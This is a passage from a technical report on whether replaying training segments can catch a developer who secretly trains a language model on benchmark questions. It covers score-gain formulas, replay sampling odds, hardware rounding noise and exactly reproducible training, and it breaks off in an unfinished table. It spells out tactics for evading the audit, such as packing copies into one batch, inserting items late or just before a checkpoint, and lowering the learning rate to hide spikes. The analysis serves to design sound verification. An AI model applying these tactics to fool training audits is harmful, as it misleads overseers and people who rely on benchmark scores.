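A trainer who wants the gain to last can insert the questions late, during fine-tuning, when developers train an already capable model further on a much smaller dataset. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to reason step by step. They trained one version on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each of six entire benchmarks. A stronger model wrote the reasoning for the benchmark questions. Across the six benchmarks, the clean version averaged 42.47% and the contaminated version 53.27%, a difference of 10.8 points.

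Three copies of each question was more exposure than it sounds in this experiment, because the copies made up about 27% of the examples in the mixture. Wang and colleagues also fine-tune for five passes over the data by default, so if they did so here, the model saw each question fifteen times.

The gains also varied by benchmark. On AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the score rose from 21.67% to 40%, equivalent to five or six more problems. The score on AMC 2023, another competition, didn't change. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues included only half the questions from each benchmark, which raised the average score by 8.82 points over clean fine-tuning.

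These gains also persisted through further training. Four more passes of fine-tuning on clean data did not lower the contaminated model's scores. Reinforcement learning weakened the signals that detection methods rely on, but the contaminated model still scored about 5 points higher than a model that was clean at both stages.

This result may be compatible with the forgetting that Bordt and colleagues observed, though it seems to conflict with it. Bordt and colleagues had to continue OLMo-7B's pretraining for 25,000 steps on new text, far more training than a few passes over a fine-tuning set. They also found that repeating the same data stops models from forgetting completely.

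It also matters when the questions enter training. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on clean data and added the benchmark questions only during reinforcement learning, the average score was 39.72%, compared with 40.53% when both stages used clean data. The reinforcement learning was short, so this doesn't show that test questions are harmless at that stage. But fine-tuning on worked solutions seems to be the more effective way to cheat.

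### The ceiling for k items

None of these experiments inserted just five questions, because the effect would be too small to measure reliably on most tests. We can still calculate the most that a given number of questions could add. Let N be the number of questions in the test and k the number that the trainer inserts. Let a be the accuracy that the model would have had on those k questions without cheating, and r its accuracy on the rest. Then

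score without the inserted items = [k·a + (N − k)·r] / N.

Suppose that the model learns the inserted questions perfectly and does no better or worse on the others. Its accuracy on the k questions becomes 1:

score with the inserted items = [k + (N − k)·r] / N.

Subtracting the first from the second gives

maximum gain = k(1 − a) / N.

With k = 5 and a = 0.4, the model would have answered two of the five questions correctly anyway, so inserting them adds three correct answers. This raises the score by 10 points on AIME (30 problems), 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), and only 0.06 points on MATH. The following table also gives the number of inserted items needed to add at least 1 or 5 points, using the same formula and a = 0.4.

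| Test | Questions (N) | Maximum gain from 5 items | Items needed for 1 point | Items needed for 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 10 points | 1 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 1.5 points | 4 | 17 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.06 points | 84 | 417 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.02 points | 235 | 1,171 |

The trainer can increase these gains by choosing which questions to insert. If the trainer tests the model first and picks five questions that it always gets wrong, then a = 0 and the maximum gains rise to 16.7 points on AIME, 2.5 on GPQA Diamond and 0.1 on MATH. Five questions picked at random from a test on which the model already scores 90% would have a = 0.9 and add only 1.7 points, even on AIME.

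A model may not memorize the inserted questions perfectly. If its accuracy on them rises from a to c rather than to 1, the gain is k(c − a)/N. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the trainer inserted all 30 AIME 2025 problems, so k = N, and perfect memorization would have raised the score by 78 points. It rose by 18. But Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on exact test items and raised its accuracy on them to 99.2%, so a determined trainer can get very close to the maximum.

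The other assumption, that the remaining questions are unaffected, matched the pretraining experiments well but is less reliable in fine-tuning. In the same experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, the model scored 65.6% on test items it had not seen, compared with 59.0% after fine-tuning on clean data. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, the two figures were almost identical (51.2% and 51.0%). Where such spillover occurs, the total gain can exceed k(1 − a)/N. On a 5,000-question test, even a tenth of a point of spillover would add more to the score than memorizing five questions, although there is no evidence that five questions can produce any spillover.

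### When a handful is worth inserting

Five memorized questions raise a score by a little more than one standard error on AIME, less than half of one on GPQA Diamond and less than a tenth of one on MATH. These figures treat the questions as a random sample from a larger pool and assume the model's true accuracy is 40%. The standard error for a test of N questions is then √(0.4 × 0.6 / N), or about 9 points on AIME, 3.5 on GPQA Diamond and 0.7 on MATH.

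Nobody could infer cheating from a jump of that size. But leaderboards often rank models by raw score, and 10 points on AIME could easily move a model past several competitors. On MATH or MMLU, five questions would rarely change a model's rank, and a trainer who wanted a visible gain would need to insert dozens or hundreds.

Even on AIME, the five inserted problems raise the score only if the model retains them until training ends. The following estimates assume that repetition affects them as it affected the multiple-choice questions in pretraining. For a model with 1.6 billion weights trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, four copies of each problem would add 2.6 points to the AIME score (5/30 of the gain on the inserted questions), and 144 copies would add 7.2. At seven times the optimal amount of data, based on the replication, four copies would add less than 0.2 points and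 144 copies about 3. AIME problems require written solutions, so the real gains from scattered copies could well be smaller, although a much larger model might retain more.

A trainer who scatters a few copies of the test items through a long pretraining run therefore risks detection for almost no benefit. Raising the score this way takes many copies, and a replay might reveal a discrepancy at any of them. Fine-tuning on the five problems at the end is more attractive, because the model has little time to forget them and the trainer can repeat them until the model answers correctly. For a short test, this could take very little training.

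## What share of a run must be replayed to hit a few items

A replay can expose an undeclared question only if the verifier re-runs a part of training in which the trainer used it. Choi and colleagues claim, without giving a calculation, that an affordable verifier will almost certainly overlook a few wrong texts. A short calculation supports this claim if the trainer used the questions in only a few places, but not if the trainer repeated a few questions many times.

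### The chance of a hit

Suppose the run consists of m units of equal length. A unit can be a whole segment or a single training step, as long as the verifier has the weights from its start and its end. The trainer used at least one undeclared item in s of these units, called the touched units, but the verifier doesn't know which ones. After the trainer has committed to the transcript, the verifier replays r different units chosen at random, so the replay share is p = r/m.

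Take the GPT-2 run with 18 segments, and suppose that the trainer touched two of them and the verifier replays three. The verifier's first pick is clean with probability 16/18. If it is, 15 of the 17 remaining segments are clean, and after another clean pick, 14 of 16. Multiplying these fractions gives a 68.6% chance of missing both touched segments, and therefore a 31.4% chance of hitting at least one. The general formula is

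chance of a hit = 1 − C(m − s, r) / C(m, r).

Here C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r units out of m, and C(m − s, r) is the number of those choices that avoid every touched unit.

A simpler formula is close enough when the run has many more units than the trainer touched. Each touched unit stays out of the verifier's sample with probability 1 − p, and these events are then nearly independent, so

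chance of a hit ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^s.

For the GPT-2 example this gives 30.6%, slightly below the exact figure.

A hit helps the verifier only if the replayed weights differ recognisably from the recorded ones. The sensitivity b is the chance that they do. Each touched unit now exposes the trainer with probability b × p, and the chance of detection is about

1 − (1 − bp)^s.

The calculations below assume the best case, b = 1, in which the verifier notices every hit. If b were one half, the verifier would have to replay twice as much of the run for the same chance of detection.

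Solving the simpler formula for p gives the replay share that a verifier needs:

| Touched units (s) | Replay share for a 50% chance | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 29% | 78% | 90% |
| 5 | 13% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 26% | 37% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1% | 1.5% |

With one touched unit, the chance of a hit equals the share of training replayed, so a verifier who wants a 95% chance of a hit must replay 95% of the run. With about 50 or more touched units, the share needed for the same chance is about 3/s, where s is the number of touched units.

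Under the simpler formula, the share of the run that must be replayed does not depend on the run's length. If a trainer alters five steps, the verifier must replay 45% of the run for a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them, whether the run has a thousand steps or a million.

### Touched steps and tokens

The formula doesn't include the undeclared items' share of training tokens either. Suppose a verifier checks the 774-million-weight model that Bordt and colleagues trained on 15.5 billion tokens. Assume that each question takes 50 tokens and each step uses a batch of 0.5 million tokens, so the run has about 31,000 steps. The verifier replays 1% of them, or 310.

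| What the trainer adds | Tokens added | Steps touched | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 questions, once each, at random positions | 500,000 | about 8,500 | almost 100% |
| The same 10,000 questions in one batch | 500,000 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 questions, once each, in five different steps | 250 | 5 | 4.9% |
| 5 questions, 144 times each, every copy in a different step | 36,000 | 720 | over 99.9% |

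The 10,000 scattered questions make up only 0.003% of the training data, but they should appear in more than a quarter of the run's steps. Some steps receive two or more questions, so the expected number of steps with at least one is 31,000 × (1 − (1 − 1/31,000)^10,000), or about 8,500. A random sample of 310 steps should contain about 85 of these and is almost certain to include at least one. Even a sample of ten steps would give the verifier a better than 95% chance of including one.

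The same 10,000 questions exactly fill one batch. If the trainer inserts that batch as a single extra step, the verifier has to pick that step out of 31,000 to detect it. Five questions placed in five separate steps add only 1/2,000 as much text, but the verifier is nearly five times as likely to pick at least one of those steps.

Choi and colleagues expect a few random segments to be enough when a trainer adds data throughout a large part of the run, and the first row of the table supports this. They are pessimistic about detecting small differences, which fits the second and third rows but not the fourth. In the fourth row, the declared dataset is wrong about five texts, but the verifier is nearly certain to hit a copy of at least one of them.

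### Repetition raises the score and the risk

A trainer must repeat five questions to benefit much from them, since a model that sees them once or twice in a long run will probably have forgotten them by the end. But each additional step that contains them is another one the verifier might replay. The trainer can reduce this risk by putting all five questions in the same batch each time, so that the number of steps containing them depends only on the number of repetitions. The following table assumes that the verifier replays 1% of the run.

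| Copies of each of 5 questions | Steps touched, one question per step | Chance of a hit | Steps touched, all five together | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.9% | 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 20 | 18% | 4 | 3.9% |
| 12 | 60 | 45% | 12 | 11% |
| 36 | 180 | 84% | 36 | 30% |
| 144 | 720 | 99.9% | 144 | 76% |

A larger set of questions doesn't raise the risk of detection unless it is too big to pack into one batch. At an estimated 50 tokens per question, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond take up about 2% of a batch, so a trainer can repeat the whole test four times and touch only four steps.

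The trainer could also put all 144 copies of each question into one batch, since the 720 texts would take up only 7% of it. But a single step updates the weights only once, however many copies the batch contains, and one update seems unlikely to teach the model as much as 144 updates that each build on the last. Bordt and colleagues inserted their questions individually at random positions, so their results don't show how well this would work.

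If packed copies work as well as scattered ones, inserting four copies of five problems gains the trainer an estimated 2.6 points on AIME, with a risk of about 4% that the replay hits a copy. This assumes a replay share of 1% and the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. With 144 copies, the estimated gain is 7.2 points and the risk is 76%. With seven times as much training data, the trainer would gain only about 3 points at the same 76% risk. Long training runs therefore help the verifier, because the model forgets more and the trainer has to repeat the questions more often.

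A trainer can largely avoid this tension between effect and concealment by inserting the items at the end of the run. Suppose that ten steps on the five problems are enough for the model to memorize them, and that these are the last ten steps. The model has no time to forget, and a verifier who replays a random 1% of the steps has a 9.6% chance of hitting at least one of the ten. The trainer may need more than ten steps, because late copies raised scores less than evenly spread ones in the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues report that memorization appears weaker near the end, as the learning rate shrinks. But a few dozen late steps would still be hard to hit at random.

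### The same problem in data storage

Companies that store files on somebody else's servers face the same sampling problem. The owner wants to know that the server still has the whole file, but downloading all of it to check would be impractical. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) proposed in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* that the owner instead ask the server to prove it has a random set of the file's blocks.

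A longer version of that work, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives an example with a file of 10,000 blocks. If the server has corrupted 1% of them, requesting 460 random blocks reveals the corruption with probability above 99%. This is the formula above with s = 100 and p = 4.6%. A file of a million blocks would also need about 460 samples, since 1% of it is 10,000 damaged blocks.

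That result makes spot-checks look much better at catching a few test items than they are. It assumes damage to a fixed percentage of the file, so the number of damaged blocks grows with the file. A trainer hiding five questions doesn't need to use them more often in a longer run. If the server has damaged only one of 10,000 blocks, a sample of 460 finds it 4.6% of the time. Ateniese and colleagues conclude that plain spot-checking gives no satisfactory guarantee against such small damage.

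They point out that server operators have different reasons to cheat. An operator who deletes rarely used data to resell the space has to delete a lot to profit, so spot-checks will catch it. An operator hiding an accident may have lost very little, but even a small loss can be serious, since a single altered bit can ruin an encrypted file.

Their remedy is to make small damage repairable. Before handing the file over, the owner sorts the blocks into groups and uses an error-correcting code to add a few check blocks to each. The owner can then rebuild a group after losing any of its blocks, up to the number of check blocks added. The owner also encrypts and shuffles the check blocks, so the server can't tell which blocks belong together. To destroy any data permanently, the server has to delete so many blocks that a random sample will very probably include some of them.

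The attacker has to do real damage and also escape detection:

chance of a successful attack = chance of damage × (1 − chance of detection).

In one configuration, Ateniese and colleagues added 12 check blocks to every 128 data blocks and had the auditor sample 1,137 blocks. In their analysis, the attacker's chance of success stayed below 1 in 100,000 for any number of deleted blocks.

Nobody can protect a training run with an error-correcting code, as one can a stored file, because the trainer controls the run. A long test offers some of the same protection, since five memorized questions barely move the score. Gaining 5 points on MATH takes 417 inserted problems if the model could already solve 40% of them. But inserting more problems doesn't necessarily raise the chance of detection, as damaging more blocks of a stored file does, because 417 problems of 100 tokens each fit easily into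 a single batch. A closer equivalent of the error-correcting code would be to score the model on questions written after the trainer had committed to the final weights, which would make the inserted questions nearly useless.

### Spending a fixed budget

Some steps are more tempting to a trainer than others, but a verifier who replays the same share of every part of the run ignores this. Suppose the verifier can re-run 2% of the steps and the trainer alters ten. Uniform sampling has an 18% chance of hitting at least one altered step, wherever the ten lie. If the verifier instead spends half the budget on the last tenth of the run, it replays 10% of the steps there and 1.1% of the earlier steps. The chance of a hit then rises to 65% if all ten altered steps are in the last tenth, but falls to 11% if all ten are earlier.

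Whether it is worth concentrating replay on the last tenth of a run depends on how fast the model forgets the inserted questions. A trainer who knows the verifier's plan can insert them just before the last tenth, with less risk of detection, and still benefit if most of the gain lasts until the end of training. The replay share should therefore rise gradually towards the end, in line with how much a trainer would gain by inserting questions at each point.

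The verifier could also replay the whole final stretch of the run instead of sampling from it, but for large models this stretch might have to be very long. OLMo-7B took 25,000 steps to lose 87% of its gain from contamination, so the verifier would have to replay the last 25,000 steps to ensure that any insertion it missed kept no more than about 13% of its original effect.

Replaying everything makes more sense for fine-tuning. A stage with 15,000 examples, like the one in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, needs very little compute compared with pretraining the same model, so the verifier can replay all of it and be certain of hitting any undeclared question there. The verifier can then check a small random sample of the pretraining. Questions scattered through pretraining must usually recur often to have a lasting effect, and the verifier can easily find those with a small sample.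 This approach is weakest for late pretraining, where inserting questions into a few dozen steps may be enough to have a lasting effect and the stretch may be too long to replay in full.

Choi and colleagues also spend part of the replay budget on suspicious segments, which is sensible against large additions. The smallest addition in their experiments was 5% extra data in one segment. That is about 25 million tokens, or 50 times the length of all 10,000 questions in the example above. Five questions are unlikely to make a segment look suspicious, so the verifier can't count on this method to pick the right segments to replay.

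The length of the replayed units also affects the chance of detection. Suppose the run of 31,000 steps has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which makes 31 segments. Replaying one segment takes as much compute as replaying 1,000 single steps, or 3.2% of the run. If the trainer used the five problems only in the last ten steps, all ten lie in one segment, and the verifier picks that segment with a probability of 3.2%. Replaying 1,000 random single steps hits at least one of the ten with a probability of 28%. If the ten steps lie in ten different segments, replaying one segment does slightly better than single steps, with a probability of 32%. Because the trainer decides where to put the problems, the verifier should plan for the clustered case and prefer short units.

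Short units require many checkpoints, and storing the weights after every step of a large run would take an enormous amount of space. Liu and Sharma avoid this with a system that replays randomly chosen steps while training is still in progress. For runs whose segments take too much compute for the verifier to replay, Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier choose a segment and the trainer retrain it on their own machines, saving checkpoints at closer intervals. The verifier then repeats the whole procedure on these shorter pieces, several times if necessary, until it can replay a single piece itself.

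Retraining a segment to save more frequent checkpoints reduces the compute needed for replay, but it doesn't make finding a single altered step more efficient. A dishonest trainer will add the undeclared question again while retraining, so the new checkpoints will be consistent with the old ones. If the trainer saves a checkpoint every ten steps, a segment of 1,000 steps has 100 pieces, and only one of them contains the question. In a run of 31 such segments, a verifier who replays one random piece re-runs 1/3,100 of the training and has a 1 in 3,100 chance of hitting the question.

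Once a replay shows a discrepancy, however, its source is easy to locate. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a binary search for the exact point where two parties' computations diverge. The trainer and the verifier compare their weights halfway through the disputed segment. If the weights match, the divergence is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They then repeat the comparison on that half. For a segment of 1,000 steps, ten comparisons are enough to find the first step that doesn't match. Because the search needs a disagreement to start from, it can help prove an insertion only after a replay has detected a discrepancy.

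### When a small chance of detection is enough

A trainer may decide not to cheat even if the verifier would probably miss it. Choi and colleagues take their covert adversary from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), a paper on cryptographic protocols for parties who don't trust one another. Its adversaries weigh the risk of detection against the benefit of cheating, and some would accept a considerable risk.

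Aumann and Lindell therefore give each protocol a deterrence factor ε, the minimum probability that the other parties detect an attempt to cheat. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens one at random to check it, so a cheat in one copy has a 50% chance of being discovered. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10, since the cheat goes undetected only if the bad copy is the one left unopened. The first row of the replay table shows the same relationship, with a 90% chance of hitting a single touched unit requiring checks on 90% of the units. Scrambled copies take little enough computation that a party can prepare nine extra ones and discard them. Re-running 90% of a large training run is infeasible, so a verifier of training data has to accept a much smaller ε.

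Repeated audits can make up for part of the difference. Suppose a developer inserts five questions into the training run of every model it releases, each in a separate step, and a verifier replays 1% of each run. The chance of replaying at least one of those steps is 4.9% per model, and the cumulative chance passes 50% after 14 models and reaches 95% after about 60. A developer that cheats only once, for its most important release, faces only a 4.9% risk. Aumann and Lindell met a similar difficulty with their definition. A party that behaves honestly in 99% of cases can be caught at most 1% of the time, so they measure the detection probability ε per attempt to cheat.

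A trainer can also keep retrying until the tampered steps go unchecked, if the rules allow withdrawing a run after seeing which steps the verifier has drawn. Liu and Sharma prevent this by registering each attempt and counting an abandoned run as a rejection. They add that with 1% of steps checked, a cheating trainer would need 100 full training runs on average to get one past the verifier. By the formula above, that holds only if the trainer tampers with about 458 steps, since 0.99^458 is about 1%. A trainer who tampers with one step gets past the verifier on the first attempt 99% of the time.

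When the chance of detection is low, deterrence depends on the penalty, and a heavy penalty is hard to justify if it sometimes falls on honest trainers. False alarms follow the same sampling formula as hits. Su and colleagues replayed 3,000 honest steps for each of four models. In the worst case, 13 steps (0.433%) fell outside their initial tolerance. A verifier who replayed a random 1% of those 3,000 steps would have had about a 12% chance of including at least one of the 13 and so rejecting an honest run. For deployment, Su and colleagues triple the tolerance, which makes false alarms rarer but leaves more room for small deviations.

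They also work out when honesty pays. Let d be the chance that the audit detects a cheat, f the chance that it rejects an honest trainer, R the payment for an accepted run, L the penalty after a rejection, and V the private benefit of a successful cheat. Since a trainer who inserts test questions saves no compute by cheating, their condition for honesty to be the better choice becomes

(d − f) × (R + L) > (1 − d) × V.

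Su and colleagues use f = 0.5% as a cautious value. If a verifier replays 1% of the steps in a run and the trainer alters five steps of that run, d is 4.9%, and R + L has to be about 22 times the benefit of the inflated score. If the trainer alters only one step, d is 1%, and the multiple rises to 198. If the trainer alters 144 steps, an R + L of less than a third of the benefit is enough.

A penalty of 22 times the benefit may be achievable when the benefit is small, such as a slightly better place on a leaderboard. It is harder when a high score helps a company raise billions from investors. In the scheme of Su and colleagues, the penalty can't exceed the deposit that the trainer pays in advance. A trainer who is caught also loses reputation, and Aumann and Lindell count on embarrassment and bad press to deter businesses and politicians. Anyone with access to the transcript and suitable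 hardware can repeat a failed replay, so a guilty trainer would find it hard to dismiss the result as the verifier's mistake.

The condition can be met only if d is greater than f. Otherwise, the audit rejects honest trainers at least as often as cheats, and no penalty can make honesty the better choice. At b = 1, with a single touched step, d is 1% and f is 0.5%, so the requirement is met. But if replaying that step showed a recognisable difference only 40% of the time, d would fall to 0.4%, and no penalty would deter the trainer.

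## Whether replaying a segment reveals a few extra items

A verifier who replays a segment containing undeclared questions still has to notice that something is wrong. The chance of noticing is the sensitivity b, which was set to 1 in the sampling formula above. The verifier compares the recorded weights with the recomputed weights at the same point in training. These usually differ a little even if the trainer was honest, so the verifier has to tolerate some difference. An undeclared question goes unnoticed if its effect on the weights falls within that tolerance.

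### The reproduction error

Choi and colleagues compare the gap between the two versions with the distance that the weights travelled during the segment. Let W₀ be the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W the recorded checkpoint at its end, and Ŵ the result of the replay. The distance ‖A − B‖ between two versions of a model is the square root of the summed squares of the differences between their weights. Then

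reproduction error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / [½ (‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)].

Suppose the recorded weights moved 9.7 units from the starting checkpoint, the recomputed weights moved 9.3, and the two end points are 0.5 apart. The reproduction error is 0.5/9.5, or about 5%. The same gap would be far more suspicious in a segment where the weights moved only 1 unit, and the reproduction error would be about 50%.

The verifier accepts a segment if its reproduction error is below a tolerance ε. An honest segment should pass with probability above 1 − δ.

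Honest replays differ because computers round, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they also add far more numbers. Most models train on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each calculation among thousands of parallel threads. Different types of GPU split the work differently, so they add the same numbers in different orders.

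Even a single GPU can give different results when it repeats a calculation. The software often runs quick speed tests first to choose the fastest routine, and the choice can change between runs. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on single training steps. They trained four small models, with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, then recomputed each recorded step ten times and took the largest distance from the original. This distance never exceeded about 0.000001 with 32-bit numbers, but it reached about 0.0006 with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores fewer digits.

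The gap widens over many steps because once the weights differ slightly, the next gradient differs too, and the following step starts from a larger difference. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained models on three types of GPU with the same software, data order and random seed, and the weights moved steadily further apart.

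Choosing a tolerance is hard without access to the trainer's hardware. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who finds differences of about 0.00000001 on their own GPU and sets the tolerance there. An honest trainer who used another type of GPU might produce a difference of 0.000001 and fail the audit. Raising the tolerance to that level protects the honest trainer but also lets a dishonest trainer's results differ by a hundred times as much. Research on proof-of-learning has found several ways to exploit loose tolerances.

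### What the experiments with added data found

Choi and colleagues tested whether replay can detect added data in their GPT-2 run. They altered the first, tenth or last of the 18 segments, one at a time, by adding either 50% more web text from the same collection as the declared data or 5% more text in the form of code, which the declared data did not focus on. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds. For comparison, they measured how far apart several honest runs of the same segment ended. Replay distinguished both kinds of addition from honest training.

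An experiment in an appendix used a slightly smaller addition, 1/32 (about 3%) more text of the same kind, in single training segments of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. The experiment used five random seeds, and replay again distinguished the altered segments from honest ones. Code is unlike web text and may push the weights in unusual directions, which would make it easier to detect, but the Pythia result shows that replay can also detect a small share of ordinary text.

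To help the verifier find the altered segment, Choi and colleagues plot how far the weights moved between each pair of consecutive checkpoints, which takes very little compute. In the GPT-2 experiment, the altered segments stood out as spikes. A verifier can find the addition by replaying the segment with the spike, rather than picking one of the 18 segments at random with a 5.6% chance of success. The plot was less reliable for Pythia, where Choi and colleagues point to a spike only for the segment in the middle of the run.

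They also suggest that a trainer might flatten a spike by temporarily using a lower learning rate than declared. A replay at the declared rate would probably expose this, but the verifier could no longer use the plot to choose which segment to replay.

All these additions were enormous compared with a few test questions. The following table assumes that a question takes 50 tokens.

| Text added to one GPT-2 segment | Tokens added | Relative to the declared segment | Result of replay |
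|---|---|---|---|
| 50% more web text | 246 million | 50% | Detected |
| 5% code | 24.6 million | 5% | Detected |
| 5 questions, 144 copies each | 36,000 | 0.007% | None reported |
| 10 questions, one copy each | 500 | 0.0001% | None reported |

Ten questions contain about 49,000 times less text than the 5% addition, so they would certainly not produce a spike. Even if the trainer put them in an extra batch of their own, the segment would have 1,001 steps instead of 1,000, and the weights would probably move at most about 0.1% further. The learning rate alone changes by much more than that between segments. In the GPT-2 run, it falls to a tenth of its peak over the last 16 segments, an average drop of 13% per segment.

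### Ten questions in a segment of 1,000 steps

Choi and colleagues report no replay of a segment with so little added text, so we can only estimate the result. Suppose the gap between the recorded and recomputed weights shrinks in proportion to the amount of added text. The verifier could then detect ten added questions only if the gap in an honest replay were at least 49,000 times smaller than the gap caused by 5% extra code.

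Hardware noise is unlikely to be that small. Srivastava and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in the order of their training data or only in the type of GPU used to train them. The models ended an average of 133.2 units apart when the data order differed and 1.1 when the GPU differed. So even reordering the data moved the weights only about 120 times as far as changing the hardware did. These were different models from the one in the GPT-2 replay experiment, and a verifier with the trainer's own type of GPU would face less noise. But the noise would have to be several hundred times lower to detect ten questions.

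The assumption of proportionality could be wrong, because training amplifies small differences. Ten questions in an early step might change the weights slightly, and hundreds of later steps might make that change noticeable. But training amplifies rounding noise in the same way, so if the trainer inserts the questions in the first step of the segment, their effect and the noise grow together. A trainer who knows where the checkpoints fall can instead insert them in the last step, when the noise has had 999 steps to grow and the effect of the questions has had none.

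Repeating the questions should make them easier to detect. Each copy pushes the weights in roughly the same direction until the model has learned the answer. Together, 144 equal pushes in the same direction move the weights 144 times as far as one push, while 144 in random directions, which is more or less how rounding errors behave, typically move them only 12 times as far (the square root of 144). The copies that raise the score therefore also raise b, and they give the verifier more steps to hit. However, the 5% addition contains almost 700 times as much text as 144 copies of five questions, so replaying a long segment could easily miss the copies too.

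For a segment of 1,000 steps and ordinary hardware noise, b is probably close to zero when the trainer inserts ten questions once.

### Ten questions in a single step

Replaying a single step gives the verifier a better chance, because it leaves out the noise from all the other steps. We can estimate the reproduction error with the simple training rule from the beginning of this report. Let g be the gradient on the declared batch, q the gradient on the undeclared questions, and f the questions' share of the tokens in the enlarged batch. The trainer's gradient was (1 − f)g + fq, but the verifier's is g. The learning rate cancels out, which leaves

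reproduction error ≈ f × ‖q − g‖ / ‖g‖.

In a GPT-2 batch of 491,520 tokens, 500 extra tokens make f about 0.1%. If q − g is as long as g, the reproduction error is also about 0.1%. The error is probably larger, because q is likely to be longer than g. The peculiarities of individual texts largely cancel out in an average over half a million tokens, but much less in an average over ten questions. If q − g is ten times as long as g, the error is about 1%.

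Whether the verifier can notice an error of 0.1% to 1% depends on the number format. Suliman and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01. If the gradient in their experiments had a length of 1, each step moved the weights by 0.01, and the largest noise they measured corresponds to a reproduction error of about 0.01% for 32-bit numbers and 6% for bfloat16. The verifier could then detect ten inserted questions with 32-bit numbers but not with bfloat16. This estimate is rough because the gradient length is an assumption and the largest of their models had less than a twentieth as many weights as GPT-2, but it suggests b could be high for one number format and close to zero for another. Modern models are commonly trained with the less precise formats.

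Larger batches make detection even harder. A batch ten times as large makes both f and the reproduction error about ten times smaller. AdamW also averages each gradient with those of earlier steps. This spreads the effect of the questions over several steps, so replaying one step shows only part of it.

The verifier might detect smaller insertions by checking the direction of the gap as well as its length. The benchmark is public, so the verifier can calculate the direction in which training on the questions would push the weights. If rounding noise points in a random direction in a model with 124 million weights, only about 1/11,000 of its length typically lies along any one line. An insertion much smaller than the noise could therefore still show up along the line the verifier checks. This works only for questions the verifier thinks to test, and real hardware noise may favour some directions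 over others.

### Making training exactly reproducible

A better solution is to remove the noise, so that an honest replay reproduces the recorded weights bit for bit. The verifier can then set the tolerance to zero and detect any undeclared question in a replayed step, unless the question has no effect on any weight.

That is extremely unlikely. The learning rate in the GPT-2 run peaks at 0.0006, and AdamW moves a typical weight by up to roughly that amount in one step. If ten questions alter this movement by 0.1%, the difference is 0.0000006. Near a weight of 0.05, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000000004 apart, so the difference is about 160 times the smallest one the computer can record there, and a change in just one of the 124 million weights would be enough.

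The simplest way to get exact replays is to use the trainer's type of GPU and the same software, with a setting that fixes the order of the calculations. In tests by Suliman and colleagues, this reduced the difference between runs to zero. Between two types of GPU, the same setting still left a difference of about 0.000001. Different types of GPU can also produce different random numbers from the same seed. Srivastava and colleagues found that five types gave the same numbers only for requests of up to 40,960 at a time, so they had to generate longer lists in pieces.

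#### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues developed a method that gives exact replays across different types of GPU. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each operation, which usually removes the small differences between GPUs. But sometimes the two GPUs' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer's GPU gives 2.4999 and the verifier's gives 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3.

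The trainer therefore keeps a log of which way they rounded, and the verifier copies those choices except when a result is very close to a whole number. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, a verifier who gets 1.9999 and also rounds down would end up with 1. For results this close, the trainer records in the log that the verifier should round normally.

With this method, they exactly reproduced the full training of an image classifier with 23 million weights and the fine-tuning of a GPT-2 model with 117 million, for every pairing of three GPU types. Rounding and logging made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. They also list the slower high-precision arithmetic as a limitation.

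The logs take up a lot of space. After compression, they took about 18 megabytes per GPT-2 step, but those steps used only 512 tokens each. If the logs grow in proportion to the tokens, a step with Choi and colleagues' 491,520-token batch would need about 17 gigabytes, and a segment of 1,000 steps about 17 terabytes. The auditor had to correct only about 20 roundings per GPT-2 step, but the trainer has to log all the roundings because nobody knows in advance which ones will need correcting.

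A dishonest trainer might falsify the log to steer the replay. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer little power, because the log can only affect how the verifier rounds. The trainer would struggle to reproduce the effect of ten test questions with a few roundings, and a log that forced thousands of corrections in one step would be suspicious.

#### Fixing the order of the calculations

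The other approach is to make every type of GPU add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a library of operations that do this. Multiplying two large tables of numbers, the most common operation in a neural network, produces a table in which each entry is a separate long sum. RepOps lets the GPU work on different entries in parallel but always adds the terms within an entry in the same order.

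This needs no rounding logs, but it prevents the GPU from splitting a long sum among several threads. The table shows how much longer training took than with the standard operations.

| Model and task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
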